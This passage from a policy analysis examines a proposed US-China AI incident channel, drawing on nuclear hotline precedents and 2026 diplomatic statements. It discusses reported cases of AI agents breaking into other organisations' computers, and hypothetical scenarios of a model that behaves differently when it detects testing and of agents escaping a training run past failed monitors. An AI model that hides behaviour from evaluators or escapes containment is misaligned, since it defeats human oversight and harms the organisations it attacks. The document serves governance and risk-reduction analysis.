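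China's diplomats give a more principled reason. In a paper for a 2023 meeting on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, they insisted that preventing crises should come before managing them, and criticised countries that create confrontation while calling for lower nuclear risks. Many Chinese strategists similarly see hotlines as a seat belt that would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. In their view, American ships and aircraft could avoid most of these emergencies by staying further away.

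The record fits the protest explanation best. In all four crises where calls went unanswered, at least one government publicly blamed the other for the event. In 2020, when the call was answered, an American general was offering reassurance about something China feared. Slow decisions probably made the silences longer. China can exchange routine military notices, as it has done for years with Russia about missile launches and forces near their border. But these are only five cases, and there may be unreported successful calls, since most crisis communications are classified.

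### Does an AI incident meet the conditions?

Notification between Washington and Moscow worked best when both sides could recognise the event, the other side might detect it without being told, staff used the line every day, and both governments feared the same outcome. The table applies these conditions to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face and to the hidden behaviour in the San Francisco lab.

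| Condition | Nuclear example | AI agents attack outside servers | A model hides a behaviour from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable trigger | A possible nuclear detonation | Usually, once someone traces the attack | No |
| Independent detection | Swedish radiation monitors | Sometimes | Only if outsiders can test the model |
| Routine use | Thousands of notices a year | Not yet | Not yet |
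| Shared fear | Accidental nuclear war | Growing | Weak |

Even the developer involved can find an AI incident hard to recognise, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion, so a developer required to notify others "immediately" might send no message for weeks. A trigger based on effects, such as an agent gaining access to another organisation's computers, would be clearer than one based on a model's intent.

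Detection by outsiders is just as uneven. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, which left OpenAI little to gain from staying silent, but Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach. Even a victim that notices an attack may not know where it came from. Scientists can use wind patterns and chemical composition to help trace radioactive material, but an agent can hide its origin by attacking through rented servers in a third country.

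Routine use would be the easiest condition to create. Nuclear staff reported missile launches and sent treaty notices, and Ruhl suggests that an AI agreement could include notices of major training runs. Developers might object to telling a rival when a run begins, but less sensitive notices, such as the date of a new public safety test, would also give staff a reason to use the line each week.

The shared fear is strongest when one country could mistake an AI accident for an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, and Chinese investigators had traced them to American servers, the investigators might well have suspected the American military. Washington would then have had the same reason to send a message as it did on September 11, because the message would protect the United States from retaliation for an attack it had not ordered.

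The San Francisco lab has no such reason to report the hidden behaviour. Nobody in Beijing would mistake it for an attack, and nobody outside the lab can detect it until the company releases the model, and perhaps not even then. It is more like the fault in Chernobyl's control rods in 1983 than the explosion three years later. Neither the 1971 agreement nor the 1986 convention requires parties to report a fault before it causes an accident.

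## What could the US-China AI incident channel carry?

The channel could carry a short alert that one country's AI agents have escaped and are attacking computers in the other. It is poorly suited to reporting a dangerous fault that has not yet harmed anyone, like the one the San Francisco lab found in a model. As of early December 2026, neither government had published rules for the channel, and there was no public sign that anyone had used it.

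### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chow reports that at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety.

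The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Later that day, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line", according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry was more reserved, confirming on September 24 that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, 华尔街见闻 reported.

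President Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday, September 25. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced one late that night.

Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, which helps when a proposal needs approval. But the Treasury does not test AI models or watch networks for intrusions, so another agency would have to supply the technical staff. The AI talks could also suffer if the trade talks broke down, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027.

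### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government released a separate statement on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
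| Status of the talks | Already established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text doesn't use it, and neither does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). An official who didn't want to report an accident could take the American wording literally and argue that no superintelligence was involved, since most researchers use that word for a machine far more capable than any human.

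Neither text commits either government to sending anything. The governments agreed to establish a channel, which is a much weaker promise than the duty in the 1971 agreement to report certain nuclear accidents immediately.

### Did the November talks take place?

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a November 10 speech in which Bessent linked the dialogue to that meeting.

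There had been little sign of a timetable. On October 8, a reporter asked Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and she suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻. On November 17 there was still no separate date. A week later, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. The caption may have been out of date, and officials could have met without telling the press.

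Bessent had led people to expect more than a conversation between presidents. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), he says he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The public results were much vaguer. President Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). President Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

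Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI in general but no agreement about the military. None of these accounts reports any progress on the incident channel. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

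### What the public documents leave open

Nobody outside the two governments knows what would count as a reportable incident, and Bessent has spoken only of "serious" ones. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public documents also don't explain who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert. There is no deadline for sending alerts, though Bessent expects them to be swift.

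These details matter most in the first hours of an emergency. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A Chinese official who receives an alert needs to know which network operators to call and whether Washington expects a reply.

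Some people in China want detailed rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, interviewed people involved in AI exchanges between the two countries. One person close to the Chinese negotiators said the two governments had very little time in September, so they had planned to take up specific questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report one.

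Penalties would probably make the channel less useful, because a government that faced one for missing a deadline would have a reason to argue that its accident had never been reportable. But Yuyuan Tantian gives a good reason for regular reporting. A collection of past cases would help both countries see how the risks are changing, and a line for rare emergencies would never build one up.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal

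The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a permanent body whose tasks would include the incident line. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, gives the body four functions.

1. The two countries develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. They routinely share information about risks, incidents and their own rules.
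3. They set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. After an incident, they consult each other and review what happened.

The order is sensible because each function makes the next one easier. Officials can't report an incident until they agree on what counts as one, and they will send clearer alerts if they have already practised on less urgent information. The review matters most to AI developers because investigators rarely know what caused an accident while they are still trying to stop it.

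A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, and the two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren want the subgroups to include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, and to cover both military and non-military matters. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone that strayed towards another country's ship.

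The model for the channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the two countries' talks on safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from past experience that such dialogues can last when the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get something useful from them. They also want the channels in place before a crisis. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the maritime talks stopped for two years.

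To define an incident, negotiators would have to decide how serious the harm must be and whether it has to affect the other country. Unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would be a practical trigger, because an engineer can check the logs for it.

The channel would probably carry more if alerts were voluntary and purely technical. A voluntary alert lets a government share something it is unsure about without admitting that it broke a rule. Technical details, such as the time of an intrusion and the addresses of the machines involved, give engineers something to investigate and make accusations less likely. Neither government has indicated whether it wants such alerts.

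Civilian agencies should run the line for accidents at companies, because a message from the Pentagon about an attack on Chinese computers could alarm the people it was meant to reassure. In the United States, the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is already staffed around the clock and could get technical help from CAISI. For China, Karson and Koh suggested the foreign ministry or the internet regulator, CAC. Routine notices could keep the line working, as they did for the nuclear centres.

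### A fault that has harmed nobody

Suppose the San Francisco lab has confirmed that its unreleased model writes attack code when nothing in the request looks like a test. For this finding to reach DeepSeek through the channel, people at six points would have to agree to pass it on.

1. The lab's managers would have to tell the US government. Reporting laws probably don't require this when the behaviour appears only in tests, so the managers could reasonably wait until they have a remedy.
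2. CAISI would have to propose sending it to China. It would normally need the lab's permission to share a trade secret, and the lab may have told CAISI on the understanding that the result went no further.
3. Other agencies would have to approve. The Commerce Department might worry about helping a competitor, and an intelligence official might prefer Chinese models to keep their faults.
4. The officials running the line would have to accept the finding as an incident. The easiest answer is that nothing has happened yet.
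5. The Chinese host would have to pass it to the right ministry. An official there might suspect that Washington was trying to slow Chinese developers down.
6. The ministry would have to tell the companies. It might warn DeepSeek and forget Moonshot, or order its own tests and keep the results.

DeepSeek would then have to decide whether to check its model. The message might contain very little by this point, because a careful official at any stage could have removed the details an engineer would need to reproduce the fault.

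Each of these people could give a respectable reason for stopping the message, and would risk little by doing so because hardly anyone would know the message had existed. Sending it would be riskier, because if DeepSeek later released a much better model, a congressional committee might ask why an American official had helped the company improve it.

The lab can reach DeepSeek much more directly by publishing the test and emailing the link, which requires no one else's approval. The government channel would make more sense if the details were too dangerous to publish, but American officials would then be more reluctant to send them to a Chinese ministry.

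The AI dialogue would suit this kind of finding better than the incident channel. If the two governments do exchange methods for testing models before release, an American official could present a way to detect models that behave differently under test without identifying the model that failed. Abiri similarly proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. But China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing before release, so Beijing may not have agreed to discuss it. The dialogue also meets too rarely for an urgent finding.

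### Escaped agents

Now suppose agents from the same lab escape during a training run. They break into a cloud company in Singapore and, from there, into the computers of a port operator in Ningbo. The lab's engineers discover this at two in the morning and can't be certain they have shut down every agent.

The lab has much stronger reasons to tell the government. The port operator may already have noticed the intrusion, and the damage could grow while the lab stays silent. The lab's managers could still hesitate because a report might be used against them in court, or because their engineers want another day to be sure.

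Washington also has a reason to forward the alert, since a prompt message could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. The message might give the time of the break-in, the addresses of the machines the agents used, the steps the lab had taken to stop them, and someone to call. It could leave out how the lab trained the model and how to reproduce the break-in.

Officials could still stop or delay the alert. Someone in Washington might think that admitting responsibility was more dangerous than saying nothing, especially if the port operator didn't seem to have noticed. In Beijing, the duty officer might not dare to reply before senior officials had decided what to say. The officer might also suspect a trick, because "our AI escaped" would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Investigators could check the addresses against the port's logs to see whether the Americans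 were describing the intrusion accurately, but they would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had ordered it.

If the alert gets through, the Chinese host would probably send it to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which could warn the port and look for other victims. DeepSeek might not hear about it, because the people defending computers need the first message, and they have no particular reason to call an AI developer while they are removing intruders.

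DeepSeek could learn from a later account of why the agents escaped, which monitors failed and what the lab changed. Under Godek and Elmgren's proposal, a review after the incident would provide that account, and industry representatives would take part. If the governments build only an emergency line, they could handle the attack well, but Chinese developers might still repeat the lab's mistake.

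### Would the known cases have qualified?

The result depends heavily on whether the harm must occur in the other country. The table applies two possible rules to real cases and to the supposed fault in San Francisco.

| Case | Known intrusion in the other country? | Known intrusion at another organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | No | Yes |
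| The ROME agent | No | No |
| MiniMax's M4 | No | Unclear |
| Hidden behaviour at the San Francisco lab | No | No |

A rule limited to intrusions in the other country would have missed all of these cases. It would be easier to negotiate, since each government has an interest in hearing about attacks on its own networks. But it would not have alerted Chinese developers, who train agents that could fail in the same way, to the two OpenAI incidents.

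The broader rule would have saved very different amounts of time in the two cases. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it, so an official alert could have given China only about a day's extra warning. The Medicare breach became public six weeks after OpenAI's security team recorded it, so an alert in August would have been much more useful. But American officials could have sent one only if OpenAI had told them first, and it had not yet told even the Australian government.

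### Politics, spying and the role of companies

Other disputes could easily disrupt the channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent praised the agreement on military AI, but in the same interview he called for American labs to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has left hotlines unanswered during earlier crises, and its leaders could ignore an AI alert as another way to protest.

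Routine use offers the channel some protection during political disputes. If junior staff exchange a test message every day, they can keep doing so unless someone orders them to stop. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue for building a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Technical staff could also work outside the trade consultations, so that a tariff dispute would not automatically close the channel. Neither measure would stop a president from ending it.

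The intelligence objection is harder to answer because it is partly true. Sending an alert reveals to the other side that a company had a powerful agent and lost control of it, and any attack method in the message could reach Chinese intelligence. Some American supporters of the talks openly call such insight a benefit, and each government would surely study whatever it received.

A fixed form could limit what each side learns. It might cover the time of the event, the affected systems and the steps needed to stop the harm, but leave out the model's design and any working exploit. The victim of an attack may already know most of what the form includes. It would work reasonably well for the port in Ningbo, but a report on the hidden behaviour would lose much of its useful detail, because another developer would want to know exactly how the model failed.

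Companies have no published role in the channel, although they will usually discover incidents and make the repairs. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the subgroups, but a few representatives could not speak for every developer. Each government could keep a list of security contacts at its own frontier developers and agree to send them any alert that doesn't need to stay secret. China's list should include Moonshot as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the American list should include xAI, which was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum in June.

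The engineers could then ask questions through their own governments without dealing directly with a foreign rival. An answer might take days and arrive with many details missing. For a company such as Z.ai, which American labs may need a licence to contact about technical matters, this route could still be better than having no lawful way to ask. Before the first alert arrived, the two governments would have to settle how their own secrecy and export rules apply.
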